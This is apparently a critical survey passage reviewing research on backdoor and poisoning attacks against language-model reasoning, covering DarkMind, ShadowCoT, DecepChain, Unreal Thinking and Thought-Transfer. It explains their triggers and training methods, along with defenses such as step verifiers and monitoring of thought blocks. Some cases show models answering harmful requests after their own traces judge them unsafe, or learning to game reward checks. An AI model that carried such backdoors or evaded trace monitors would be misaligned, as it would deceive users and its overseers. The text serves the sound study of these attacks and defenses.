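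Guo and colleagues suggest that later steps combine earlier results and so reflect the accumulated changes. Another explanation is that most of these questions needed only two or three steps, and GPT-4o tended to apply the rule when it added up the total. In one printed example that fits this explanation, a family earns 6 dollars for cans and 6 dollars for newspapers, and the model reaches the correct total of 12 dollars before it applies the rule and answers 13. Here the instant trigger works much like a retrospective one. The chain also contains two different totals, which a careful reader would question.

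Models also applied the rule to the wrong steps. In another printed solution to the same problem, the model added 1 to the price in each multiplication and answered 29 dollars. The attacker wanted a small error in one addition, but this answer is more than twice the correct total.

### What the retrospective check contributes

A retrospective trigger depends on the model correctly judging whether the cue appeared. Guo and colleagues tested how much the instruction to look back helps by removing it from a common-word attack on GPT-4o with CSQA. Recognition fell from 86% to 67%, and activations on questions without the word rose from 13 to 44.

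The drop is larger than it looks from the two percentages. If this test used 100 questions, like the main experiments, the word appeared in the reasoning for about 48 of them, judging by the counts. A model that altered every answer would then have an F1 score of 65%. GPT-4o's score of 67% without the check is barely higher, so it was hardly distinguishing reasoning that contained the word from reasoning that did not.

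The same counts show that the intact attack, with the check in place, still made GPT-4o alter 13 of about 52 answers it should have left alone. Errors on a quarter of clean questions would lower accuracy by about 18 percentage points, but the reported loss on CSQA is only 3.4 points. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either the accuracy test used different conditions or the attack is easier to notice in ordinary use than the table suggests.

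### Keeping the altered steps plausible

To avoid a last step as conspicuous as BadChain's, Guo and colleagues ask the customized model to work out a clean solution silently and then to write an altered one that stays close to it. They express closeness as a loss:

L = λ · L_token + (1 − λ) · L_sem

L_token is the Wasserstein distance between the two solutions' word frequencies, which measures how much one set of frequencies must shift to match the other. L_sem is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the solutions' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1.

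The formula most likely works as an elaborate request to keep the two solutions similar, because a model that follows written instructions cannot run an optimizer on its own output or read off embeddings reliably. The request worked with o1, whose altered solutions were on average 99.6% similar to the clean ones when λ was 1, but GPT-3.5 often failed to follow it. The extra work added 5% to 8% to o1's response time.

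Similarity to a clean solution is also an odd measure of stealth, because the user never sees the clean solution. In one printed example, the question is whether flying fish have good eyesight. The clean answer is that they have large eyes and see well. The altered answer, with the same three-step structure, is that they have small eyes and see poorly. A reader who knows about fish would reject the altered answer at once, despite its similar wording.

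More seriously for the attacker, o1's thinking revealed the attack in plain English. In a printed record of its thinking about the fish, o1 wrote that if the cue appears, "I'll reverse the result, justify the reasoning, and consider the implications". The solution it wrote afterwards looks innocent, so a provider that monitors the thought block has a much better chance of catching the attack than a user who reads only the final explanation.

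The developer can also choose the sample questions that customized models often show users first. Guo and colleagues had a model solve each candidate question several times and kept those whose solutions seldom contained the cue. With addition as the cue, the share of sample questions that contained it fell from 23% to 4%. A customer who tries only the sample questions will therefore usually get correct answers.

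### A random-number flaw in generated code

Guo and colleagues also built a customized model that writes functions for generating verification codes. When its reasoning contains certain security-related words, a hidden rule makes it replace a secure random-number function with an ordinary one and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The program passes normal tests because its output still looks random, but someone who collects enough of the numbers can work out the generator's internal state and predict the next code.

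In five runs on 50 prompts with GPT-4o, trigger recognition averaged 98.0% and accuracy 97.5%. This is a more convincing use of a latent trigger than false arithmetic, because the cue appears in the tasks where the damage matters and a user who runs the program sees nothing wrong. However, the test covered only one substitution in one kind of function. The flaw also remains in the finished code, where a reviewer or an automated checker for unsafe random-number functions can find it without reading the model's reasoning.

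### Detecting the attack from its output

DarkMind uses no demonstrations, so shuffling them cannot stop it. Guo and colleagues instead tried a defense that compares how often different tokens occur in a suspect model's replies and in ordinary ones. They collected 100 replies from GPT-4o on CSQA with the attack and 100 without it. The token distributions differed clearly because the attacked model wrote out its search for the cue along with its answer. A small change to the attack defeated the defense by making the token statistics nearly match those of ordinary replies, but it also lowered the rates of cue recognition and attack success by about three percentage points each.

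Guo and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of a model's output is not reliable enough to detect DarkMind. Their experiment supports this for word counts, which reflect the style of a reply and not whether its steps are sound. A checker that reads the steps has more information, as the group's later work on defense shows. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small verifier models to read a finished reasoning trace and mark each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps. In one family of test traces, the reasoning switches to an unauthorized rule when a hidden condition holds, as in DarkMind. On these traces, a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters scored 91.0% on a strict measure, in which a verdict counts as correct only if every step has the right label, while an untrained model with 20 billion parameters scored 32.2%.

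After the first stage of training, a verifier could accept a false step because the words around it sounded normal, a weakness that DarkMind's operator trigger would exploit. In one test problem, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva, but the trace calculates Minerva's total as 813 + 125. The verifier accepted this step and the next one, which used the false total but had correct arithmetic. A second stage of training rewarded the verifier for locating unsupported steps, which made it rely more on the relation between the numbers and less on the wording.

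The trained verifier still wrongly flagged 7.0% of sound traces. When an attacking model could rewrite each trace up to 20 times and see the verdict after each attempt, it found an accepted version for 26.7% of them. The traces were also synthetic and made to fit known attack patterns, so the 91.0% is not a detection rate for working DarkMind products. Customers also can't use this kind of verifier if their provider shows them only a summary of the trace.

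### A backdoor or a malicious prompt

DarkMind works through the developer's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. If those instructions are deleted, the behavior disappears, and the same model works normally in every other product. One could reasonably object that this is a malicious system prompt (a system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before each conversation) and not a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues accept the technical difference but still call their attack a backdoor because it has the usual goals of one, which are to produce normal answers to ordinary inputs and the attacker's answers to triggered ones. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) treats malicious system prompts as a separate type of attack because one poisoned prompt can affect every later conversation.

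DarkMind fits the behavioral definition of a backdoor, but the backdoor is in the customized product's instructions rather than the model's weights. This matters mainly for defenders, who have to examine the instructions. The platform's operator can do that, but users and businesses that build a customized model into their own software cannot, because platforms keep instructions private to protect the people who wrote them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) assumes that system prompts are hidden from deployers as well as users. That may be true for a company that buys a finished service, but not for a platform that stores the prompts.

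Readable instructions are only useful if someone checks them well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, people and automated systems review the store's customized models, and users can report them. Zhang and colleagues tested automated review by adding a simple hidden rule to 198 real prompts from the store. When GPT-4 judged each prompt as a whole, it caught 84.8% of the altered prompts but flagged 25% of the clean ones. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked the prompts sentence by sentence, both caught every planted rule, but GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean prompts.

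Zhang and colleagues consider even that error rate impractical, because it would mean 174,000 false alarms among 3 million customized models. This seems too pessimistic. They mention a long prompt of 1,084 words and a slow reading speed of 170 words a minute. Even at that length and speed, reading all 174,000 flagged prompts would take about 18,500 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person. A large company could afford that, and a second automated check would shorten the list first. It is less clear whether the original check would catch DarkMind. The planted rule in this test was a single blunt sentence, while DarkMind's rules are longer and are mixed with legitimate instructions on how to reason. On the other hand, an instruction to change the result of an addition has no obvious innocent purpose. Hu and colleagues expect that better auditing of instructions would weaken related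 attacks, but nobody appears to have run a sentence-level check on DarkMind itself.

Platform review has missed abuses that are easier to recognize than a wrong sum. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a system that collected more than 750,000 customized models from the GPT Store over eight months. Thousands of them broke the platform's rules, some with malicious instructions hidden in their prompts. These models helped with illegal activities or sent users to harmful websites.

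OpenAI is closing the platform that DarkMind was designed for. OpenAI's help page *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for customized models in affected Enterprise workspaces. OpenAI is moving the creators of these models to plugins, which also package reusable instructions.

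## ShadowCoT: corrupted reasoning trained into the weights

BadChain and DarkMind work through text that the model reads, so anyone who can see the prompt or the instructions can find the attack. ShadowCoT changes the model itself. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a small part of an open model so that a trigger in the question makes it take a false reasoning step and give the answer that follows from it. They report that the attack often succeeds and is rarely detected. However, several of their figures conflict, and the attack needs extra software that an ordinary model file doesn't contain.

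### How the attack works

A language model contains many attention heads, components that each determine how much one token draws on the others. Zhao and colleagues first look for the heads that matter most for a task such as arithmetic. They list the tokens that carry the task's meaning, such as numbers and operators, and score each head by how much attention it gives them. They keep the heads that score above a threshold, except those that also score highly on general text.

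Zhao and colleagues probably did not use the printed formula for this score. It divides a head's attention to the listed tokens in task texts by its total attention in general texts. In a standard model, the attention weights for each token sum to 1, so the total equals the number of tokens. A head could reach the paper's threshold of 1.8 only if the task texts were on average at least 1.8 times as long as the general ones. Training only the chosen heads still seems to help. When they trained whole attention layers in Mistral-7B instead, the attack success rate fell from 91.3% to 85.2%, even though the number of trained parameters rose from 10 million to 65 million.

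The training has three rounds. In the first, the chosen heads learn from triggered questions paired with chains that read well but contain an error. Zhao and colleagues assembled more than 12,000 such chains, most of them written by other language models. In the second round, the model writes its own chains, and reinforcement learning rewards those that a separate scoring model rates as fluent and inconspicuous. People then filter these chains, and the third round fine-tunes the heads on those that remain.

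As the paper describes it, the second-round reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is wrong, so a sound chain could score just as well. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later attack of the same kind, directly rewards wrong answers when the trigger is present and correct answers when it is absent. Its models soon learned to earn the reward by giving the correct answer first and a wrong one after it. Shen and colleagues closed this loophole by also rewarding responses that pass a few format checks, one of which allows only a single answer.

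ShadowCoT also intervenes while the model is generating text. The residual stream is the running set of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. Zhao and colleagues push it slightly in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, and limit the size of the push so that it resembles normal variation. A second component turns the altered state into a bias on the choice of the next token:

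logits′_t = logits_t + γ · t · v

Here logits_t are the model's scores for the possible next tokens at position t, v is the bias and γ sets its strength. Because the bias grows with t, it should affect late steps more than early ones.

### Three ways to count a success

Zhao and colleagues use three measures, all on triggered questions:

- The attack success rate is the share of questions with a wrong final answer, whatever that answer is.
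- The hijacking success rate is the share in which a given reasoning step differs from the same step of the reference solution.
- The answer-only divergence rate is the share with a wrong final answer although every step matches the reference.

An example in *ShadowCoT Supplementary*, the paper's appendix, shows the difference between a hijacked step and an answer-only divergence. Tom buys three pens at 2 dollars each and a notebook for 4 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar bill. In the altered chain, 6 + 4 becomes 9, so his change comes to 11 dollars instead of 10. This counts as a successful attack with a hijacked step. If the model had correctly worked out 6 + 4 = 10 and 20 − 10 = 10 but then answered 11, the attack would still count as successful, but as an answer-only divergence.

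A high answer-only divergence rate means that the trigger often changes the answer without producing the planted reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call shortcutting. They found notably more of it in LLaMA-2-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in Mistral-7B, especially on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. In those two models, the training seems to have partly produced an ordinary backdoor, where the model reasons soundly and then gives the wrong answer. A defender can catch a shortcut with a consistency check, which compares the last step with the answer. A fully corrupted chain agrees with its answer, so the defender has to check the individual steps.

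The second and third measures depend on the rule for matching steps, which the paper does not explain. Correct solutions can order their steps differently or combine two steps into one. A strict comparison would count these harmless differences as hijacking and also hide some shortcuts. A hijacking rate for questions without a trigger would show how often this happens, but the paper does not give one.

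The step-by-step results raise the same doubt. In Mistral-7B, the first step differed from the reference in 75.6% of triggered chains and the fifth in 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that late steps are more vulnerable, but we would expect the rate to rise anyway, because one false step usually makes the next ones false too. They also report that Mistral's chains most often first deviate around step 4. That can't be right if three-quarters of the chains deviate at step 1, unless the two tests compared steps differently.

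### Results on four small models

Zhao and colleagues tested four small open models: Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They used the benchmarks GSM8K, AQUA-RAT, StrategyQA and ProofNet, which they describe as a set of formal logic problems. Each test used 400 triggered questions. The table shows the attack success rate followed by the hijacking success rate for the two models they found most vulnerable.

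| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 94.4% / 89.7% | 87.2% / 80.3% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% / 71.9% | 87.2% / 77.8% |
| ProofNet | 88.3% / 82.1% | 90.7% / 83.6% |
| StrategyQA | 93.4% / 87.3% | 91.2% / 86.1% |
| Average | 88.4% / 82.8% | 89.1% / 81.9% |

The abstract says that ShadowCoT "consistently" achieves an attack success rate of 94.4% and a hijacking success rate of 88.4%. The first figure is the highest result in the study, for Mistral-7B on AQUA-RAT. The second matches Mistral's average attack success rate, while its average hijacking rate is 82.8%. A later test of the attack's components does report a hijacking rate of 88.4%, but with an attack success rate of 91.3%. Either way, the abstract pairs figures from different results, and neither is typical of the four models. A fair summary for Mistral and Falcon is that just under 90% of triggered answers were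 wrong and just over 80% of steps were altered.

A larger discrepancy affects the comparison with other attacks. The table above gives Mistral-7B an attack success rate of 77.4% on GSM8K, but the comparison table gives 91.1% for the same model and benchmark. With 400 questions, chance would explain a difference of a few percentage points at most. The three rival attacks scored 81.2% to 86.5% on that test, so ShadowCoT ranks first with the higher figure and last with the lower one. Even with the lower figure, it would still have the highest average over the four tests, 87.7% compared with 84.9% for DarkMind.

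The version of DarkMind in this comparison may also differ from the original. Zhao and colleagues describe DarkMind as encoding triggers in embeddings, but the original attack consists of written instructions.

### Fluent text with visible errors

Zhao and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. Under GPT-2, ShadowCoT's chains had an average perplexity of 24.7, compared with 34.4 for DarkMind and 41.9 for BadChain. Three detection methods flagged an average of 11.7% of ShadowCoT's chains, compared with 32.2% of DarkMind's and 42.3% of BadChain's. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the same methods flagged clean chains, so the methods may have flagged ShadowCoT's chains no more often than clean ones.

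Fluency is also a weak test of whether a chain would fool anyone. The appendix shows fluent chains with errors that are easy to catch. One step is 6 + 4 = 9, which a calculator would catch. Another is 8 + 4 = 12 where the question calls for 8 + 3, which a reader would catch by looking back at the question. In the worst example, the question is whether Napoleon was born before the American Revolution. The chain puts his birth in 1779, says that 1779 comes before 1776, and answers yes. The appendix marks this answer as incorrect, but it is correct because Napoleon was born in 1769. A labeling error like that in the test data would make the attack success rate less reliable, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

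Shen and colleagues go further and say that ShadowCoT leaves signs of manipulation that people can easily identify. The printed examples give this some support, but Shen and colleagues did not run ShadowCoT in their comparison of attacks. Their own method starts from wrong solutions the model itself produced, which are more likely to contain the kinds of mistake it normally makes.

### Ordinary errors counted as successes

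ShadowCoT's attack success rate, like DarkMind's looser measure, also counts a model's ordinary errors. Shen and colleagues correct for this with a relative attack score:

RAS = max(A_clean − A_trig, 0) / A_clean

A_clean is the model's accuracy without the trigger and A_trig its accuracy with it. The score estimates the share of the model's normally correct answers that the attack makes wrong. Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracy only for Mistral-7B, and the last column below applies the formula to their figures.

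| Benchmark | Wrong answers with the trigger | Wrong answers without it | Relative attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 94.4% | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 8.3% | 75.4% |
| ProofNet | 88.3% | 14.1% | 86.4% |
| StrategyQA | 93.4% | 10.9% | 92.6% |

With the reported numbers, the correction removes at most two percentage points, so the objection hardly matters. But the clean accuracies are surprisingly high. Zhao and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems before the attack. GPT-4 solved 91.2% in the BadChain experiments. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 39% for DeepSeek-7B, another early model of the same size, and 89% for the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

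Fine-tuning on similar problems may have raised Mistral's accuracy, and another result in the paper is consistent with a high clean accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained the attack on StrategyQA and tested it on GSM8K, only 23.8% of the answers were wrong. But if the true clean accuracy were nearer 40%, an attack success rate of 77.4% would correspond to a relative score of only 43.5%.

The problem is more serious for the other three models, because the study doesn't report their clean accuracy. Falcon-7B's attack success rate on GSM8K is 87.2%, but a model with no backdoor would get the same rate if it could solve only about one in eight of the problems. The hijacking rates can't separate the effect of the attack from a lack of skill either, because a weak model's ordinary mistakes also produce steps that differ from the reference.

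### Whether a download would carry the attack

As Zhao and colleagues designed it, ShadowCoT uses a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to compare the user's question with the trigger phrase. A switch replaces the original weights of the chosen heads with the altered ones only if the two are similar enough. This design would not work like most backdoor attacks on weights, in which the attacker uploads a model and the victim runs it with standard software.

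A normal weights file holds one set of values for each head, and standard software has no encoder, switch or component that adds a growing bias to each token. If the attacker uploaded only the altered heads, they would be active on every question, and users would soon notice the errors. The attacker could include custom code with the model, but the victim would have to run it and could read it first. An attacker who can run code on a victim's computer can also do much more harm than making a model give wrong answers. Hosting the model as a paid service avoids these problems, but the attacker could then change the answers directly.

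The switch also changes what the clean accuracy figures mean. Zhao and colleagues report that Mistral's accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average without the trigger, and take this as evidence that the backdoor stays dormant. But when the switch is off, the model runs on its original weights, so its accuracy should not change at all. The small loss probably comes from random variation or from a few questions that set off the switch by mistake. The result shows that the encoder rarely misfires, but it is little evidence of how well the altered weights would escape notice without the switch.

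Even the encoder's part is hard to follow. The printed rule compares the whole question with the trigger phrase and requires a similarity of about 0.9. Tom's question is mostly about pens and change, so adding a short phrase about careful reasoning probably wouldn't make it similar enough. The working version may have compared only part of the input.

Tests of the attack's components give some idea of how well it would work without the extra software. Without the nudges during generation, the attack success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 91.3% to 78.4%. With all 7 billion parameters fine-tuned, the rate was 93.1%. A fully fine-tuned model could in principle recognize the trigger by itself and be distributed as an ordinary download, but the paper doesn't report whether that test still used the switch or how the model did on clean questions. The original design's main advantage is that it changes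 only 0.15% of the parameters, but that matters little to this attacker because the victim downloads the whole model anyway.

DecepChain is better evidence that corrupted reasoning can be trained into ordinary weights. Shen and colleagues use standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with no separate encoder, and report that more than 95% of triggered answers were wrong in most tests, with little loss of accuracy when the trigger was absent. They tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. So the general threat that Zhao and colleagues describe is real, even though ShadowCoT itself would be awkward to distribute.

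### The two-stage attack of 2026

*Unreal Thinking*, published in April 2026, puts a backdoor into a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that users attach to an open model. The adapter learns to recognize a fixed trigger phrase by itself, so it needs no encoder or switch. The backdoor also has a different goal, which is to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

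Chang and colleagues trained the answer and the reasoning trace separately. In the first stage, they paired triggered requests with harmful answers but kept harmless or refusing traces. In the second, they used 80 examples in which the trace supports the harmful answer. They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests. After the first stage, 90% to 100% of triggered requests produced a harmful answer, but none of the traces showed the attacker's reasoning pattern. After the second, harmful answers were about as common, and at least 98% of the traces followed the pattern. Without the trigger, at most 3% of answers were harmful after either stage.

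The first stage is designed to produce something close to answer-only divergence. In one printed example, the model writes in its trace that a request for help in hurting people is unsafe and should not be answered, then answers it. An attacker can therefore train directly for the behavior that Zhao and colleagues observed as a side effect in weaker models, and a monitor that reads only the trace would miss it.

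The second stage is less stealthy than one might expect from its success rate. Chang and colleagues detect the planted pattern by searching for certain keywords, and in their printed example the trace opens with an announcement of the special mode named in the trigger. The trigger is a conspicuous phrase in capital letters. The attack shows that an ordinary adapter can control both the trace and the answer, but it doesn't reproduce the subtle errors that ShadowCoT is meant to produce.

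Chang and colleagues also largely removed the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned the attacked models on traces that check whether a request is safe, and harmful answers to triggered requests fell to 1% or less. The repaired models also refused more harmless requests. DeepSeek-7B's rate of outright refusal on safe prompts rose from 15% to 34%.

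## Poisoning only the reasoning in training data

ShadowCoT's training examples pair false reasoning with false answers, so a developer who checks the answers might find the poison. Two studies, which share four researchers, left every question and answer unchanged and altered only the reasoning traces, so checking the answers would not reveal the poison. In the 2025 study *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster and colleagues tried to make a model solve the wrong problem. They diverted most of its traces but changed few of its answers. In January 2026, Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues reported in *Thought-Transfer* that altering ten traces in a thousand could put an advertisement into most answers on a chosen topic. The results probably differ mainly because only the 2025 study's training data contained correct answers to the questions under attack.

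### False links between problems

Foerster and colleagues call their method decomposed reasoning poison. It has no trigger phrase. The problem itself is the trigger, however the user words it, and the poison consists of false claims that one problem is equivalent to another. Their main test uses four problems. Each takes a whole number x and asks for the last three digits of a product:

- the factorial, 1 × 2 × … × x
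- the product of the first x Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …, where each number is the sum of the two before it)
- the product of the first x Lucas numbers (1, 3, 4, 7, 11, …, which follow the same rule from a different start)
- the product of the first x Mersenne numbers (1, 3, 7, 15, 31, …, each one less than a power of 2)

For x = 5, the answers are 120, 30, 924 and 765. The problems look alike, but solving one does not solve another.

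In a poisoned example, the problem is to compute the factorial, and the trace begins with steps toward solving it. A few sentences later, there is a statement that the factorial matches the Fibonacci product, and the rest of the trace is a solution to that problem instead. The final answer is still correct for the factorial. Other examples link the Fibonacci product to the Lucas product, and the Lucas product to the Mersenne product. A model that combined two links could get from the factorial to the Lucas product, even though an auditor would find no single example that connects them.

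Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the s1 dataset, which contains 1,000 high-quality problems with long traces, plus up to 70 poisoned examples for each of the three links. At most, poisoned examples made up 17.4% of the data. The researchers then asked the model 100 new questions about each of the four problems. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on a different problem, and an answer as poisoned only if the answer block addressed a different problem.

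| Poisoned examples per link | Diverted traces | Poisoned answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 73.00% |
| 20 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.00% |
| 40 | 30.75% | 4.50% | 66.00% |
| 60 | 57.50% | 13.00% | 66.75% |
| 70 | 63.75% | 14.00% | 68.00% |

The 63.75% understates how well the model learned the links, because a quarter of the questions are on the Mersenne problem, which has no onward link. Foerster and colleagues exclude those questions and get 85%. That is a little high, because their count still includes some backward diversions, perhaps from the Mersenne problem. The model diverted forward on about 77% of the questions on the other three problems.

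The model rarely combined links. At the highest poison rate, 3% of factorial traces ended on the Lucas product and none reached the Mersenne product. The highest figures at any poison rate were 9% and 3%, respectively. Nearly all diverted traces therefore repeated a single link stated explicitly in the training data, and the splitting the method is named for contributed little.

Two sets of programming problems showed a similar pattern at lower rates. The attack diverted 41.25% of traces and 9.25% of answers on problems about overlapping intervals, and 35.75% of traces and 8.25% of answers on problems about sequences of numbers. Poisoning did little harm to general ability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the most heavily poisoned model scored 89.8%, compared with 89.0% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

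The share of correct answers barely moved while the share of diverted traces rose sixfold. This is partly because the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in three zeros from x = 15 onward, so a model that solves the wrong one still gives the right digits. But the Lucas product never ends in a zero, because no Lucas number is divisible by 5. At the highest poison rate, 79% of the Fibonacci traces ended on the Lucas product, so if the answers had followed the traces, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

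### Self-correction

Foerster and colleagues propose two causes for the low rate of poisoned answers. One is that the model detects the false link and corrects for it in its reasoning. In 17 of 680 traces, the model explicitly discussed the mismatch. In one of these, it alternated between reading the question as the factorial and as the Fibonacci product, considered a mistranslation from Chinese, and then solved the Fibonacci product anyway. In other traces, the model mentioned a link without following it or returned to the original problem without comment, but the paper doesn't count these.

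The gap between 63.75% and 14% must arise after the trace has ended. Self-correction within the trace can't explain it, because a trace that returns to the original problem doesn't count as diverted. Self-correction may explain why the model didn't divert more of its traces.

### The break between thought and answer

The other proposed cause is a disconnect between the thought block and the answer block, each of which opens with a special marker. Foerster and colleagues suggest that their model learned to associate the false links with the marker that opens the thought block, and normal reasoning with the one that opens the answer block. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the model tended to switch problems at each one.

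To test this idea, they added a marker, a short random string, where the wrong problem begins in each poisoned trace. When they also placed it at the start of the answer block, the rate of poisoned answers rose from 14.00% to 19.25% with 70 examples per link, and from 4.50% to 8.25% with 40. The markers seem to influence which problem the model works on, but about four in five answers stayed on the original problem. The paper reports a gain of up to 165%, but the printed rates show an increase of at most 83%.

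An answer block can return to the original problem and still get it wrong. In one printed example, the problem is to find the fewest of six intervals to remove so that none overlap. The trace switches to counting the meeting rooms the intervals would need, and the answer block then returns to the intervals and gives 3. Foerster and colleagues use this example to illustrate answers that remain correct, but four of the intervals can be kept without overlap, so the correct answer is 2. A model that has used its thought block on another problem must solve the original one in a few lines, and the attack can cause a wrong answer without being counted as a success.

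The 14% figure probably also understates the traces' influence. In some outputs, the text of the answer block returned to the original problem but copied the diverted trace's numerical result. Such an answer is not poisoned under the printed definition because it never addresses a different problem.

### Do clean answers teach the model to ignore its trace?

Foerster and colleagues describe the disconnect as an emergent form of robustness. They also raise a simpler explanation, which is that the model learns in training to disregard the trace on these questions, because each poisoned example pairs a trace about one problem with the correct answer to another.

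One of their own experiments supports this. They gave the examples for the last link false answers that matched the traces, and left the answers for the other two links clean. On new questions, 84% of the answers for the last link were poisoned, compared with an average of 14% for the other two. There is evidently no fixed barrier between the blocks, and the model's answers followed the pattern in the training answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the trace caused the false answers, because the model could have learned them directly from the question, as in an ordinary backdoor.

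In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic school arithmetic, giving each problem its correct answer but a trace from an unrelated problem. The models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 81.7% of problems no longer than those in training. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on valid traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems.

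Fine-tuning on incorrect reasoning traces can make a model's own traces much less accurate with little loss in answer accuracy. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a model fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers had an answer accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 82.0% for a model fine-tuned on correct traces. By one measure, the first model's trace accuracy was 21.6%, compared with 60.0% for the second.

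Clean answers can therefore teach a model to bypass its reasoning trace, at least on problems short enough to solve without one. The factorial questions are short enough, because counting the factors of 5 is all that most of them require. In one printed trace, the model had already shown that 54! ends in three zeros before it moved on to the Fibonacci product, so the answer block could use that correct result. The same attack might do more damage on a problem that needs a long derivation, because the model would have no such shortcut.

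The disconnect between trace and answer can also occur without poisoned training. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the thought block in ordinary reasoning models. On school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models they tested carried the error through to a wrong result in the trace but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. A smaller Qwen3 model corrected it in the trace in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer after a wrong result in the trace in 20.1%.

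Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error rather than just ignoring the trace. When they hid the question, leaving the trace as the only source of information, the R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. The trace still contained the numbers from the question, so a model could redo the sum. A passage about Lucas numbers would give a model nothing to redo if the question was about something else. Recovery also seems to depend on the error having been inserted. When the models made their own mistakes, the answer block was correct after at most about one in ten wrong traces.

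Reasoning models will therefore redo a simple step in the answer block even without poisoned training, and the clean answers in the poisoned data probably reinforced that habit. Foerster and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would insert diverted traces into the thought block of an unpoisoned model and measure how often its answers follow them. Until someone runs that test, the robustness they found is best understood as specific to fairly easy problems with clean training answers.

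### Thought-Transfer

Chaudhari and colleagues separate the examples that the attacker alters from the questions that the attacker wants to influence. The altered examples, which they call carriers, might be organic chemistry problems, while the target might be online privacy, a topic on which the dataset has no questions. The attacker has a language model write reasoning that recommends a certain product in response to privacy questions, then blends each piece into a carrier's reasoning trace, leaving the carrier's question and correct answer unchanged.

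One poisoned training example contains a question about which of three compounds would work best in a reaction. The altered trace starts with the chemistry, then compares choosing reagents carefully with protecting research data online. This leads into a recommendation of NordVPN, a commercial service that encrypts a user's internet traffic. The trace then returns to the chemistry and picks the right compound. A cruder method pastes the whole privacy passage after the chemistry. Blending the recommendation into the reasoning is harder to notice and worked at least as well.

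For most tests, Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the s1 data after altering 10 of its 1,000 traces. They then asked the model 100 new questions on the target topic and counted the attack as successful when the response, not only the trace, showed the planted behavior. The table gives the results for blended traces.

| Planted behavior | Carriers | Success rate |
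|---|---|---|
| Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | Chemistry problems | 79.0% |
| Claiming that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Chemistry problems | 43.0% |
| Recommending NordVPN in privacy advice | Chemistry problems | 69.0% |
| Overstating the anonymity that a VPN provides | Chemistry problems | 22.0% |
| Importing an unverified library in web-scraping code | Various programming tasks | 98% |

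Aromaticity is a kind of stability found in certain ring-shaped molecules, many of which do not resemble benzene. In one printed response, the model wrongly denies that such a molecule is aromatic. In another, it correctly says that a molecule is not aromatic but gives the planted reason. If both count as successes, as the definition suggests, the 43.0% measures how often the false idea appears, not how often the user gets a wrong answer.

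The code result comes from a larger dataset of 20,000 examples, of which 200 were carriers. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the high rate to the distinctive import line, the predictable syntax of code and the variety of the carriers. The poison rate was still 1%, but the model was trained on twenty times as many altered traces, which may also have helped. The planted line would harm users only if the attacker also published a malicious package under the false name.

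The attack has no trigger phrase, but the topic works as one. The textbook and the false claim about aromaticity appeared in 0% of responses to questions about other subjects, such as physics and mathematics. A topic is a much broader cue than a rare phrase, and it removes the main practical difficulty of BadChain because users supply the cue whenever they ask about the topic. The paper does not report a rate on other topics for NordVPN. This omission matters because the carriers put NordVPN into chemistry traces, so a stray recommendation would be most likely on chemistry questions.

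Further training did not easily remove the behavior. After more fine-tuning on clean data, the attack's success rate on one poisoned model fell from 81% to 80%. Two rounds of preference training, which rewards better solutions over worse ones, reduced the rate on a smaller model from 60% to 51%, but cut the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 63.8% to 51.2%.

The advertisement appeared about 80% of the time regardless of how many tokens the model could use for thinking. The false concept became less common as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but returned at 4,096 and above. Chaudhari and colleagues interpret the initial drop as self-correction.

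Benchmark scores would give a developer little reason to suspect the data. The model with the NordVPN recommendation scored 88.2% on MATH-500, up from 78.0% before fine-tuning. The improvement comes from the reasoning data as a whole, since the earlier model had not been trained on any of it. Scores also stayed stable as the share of altered traces rose.

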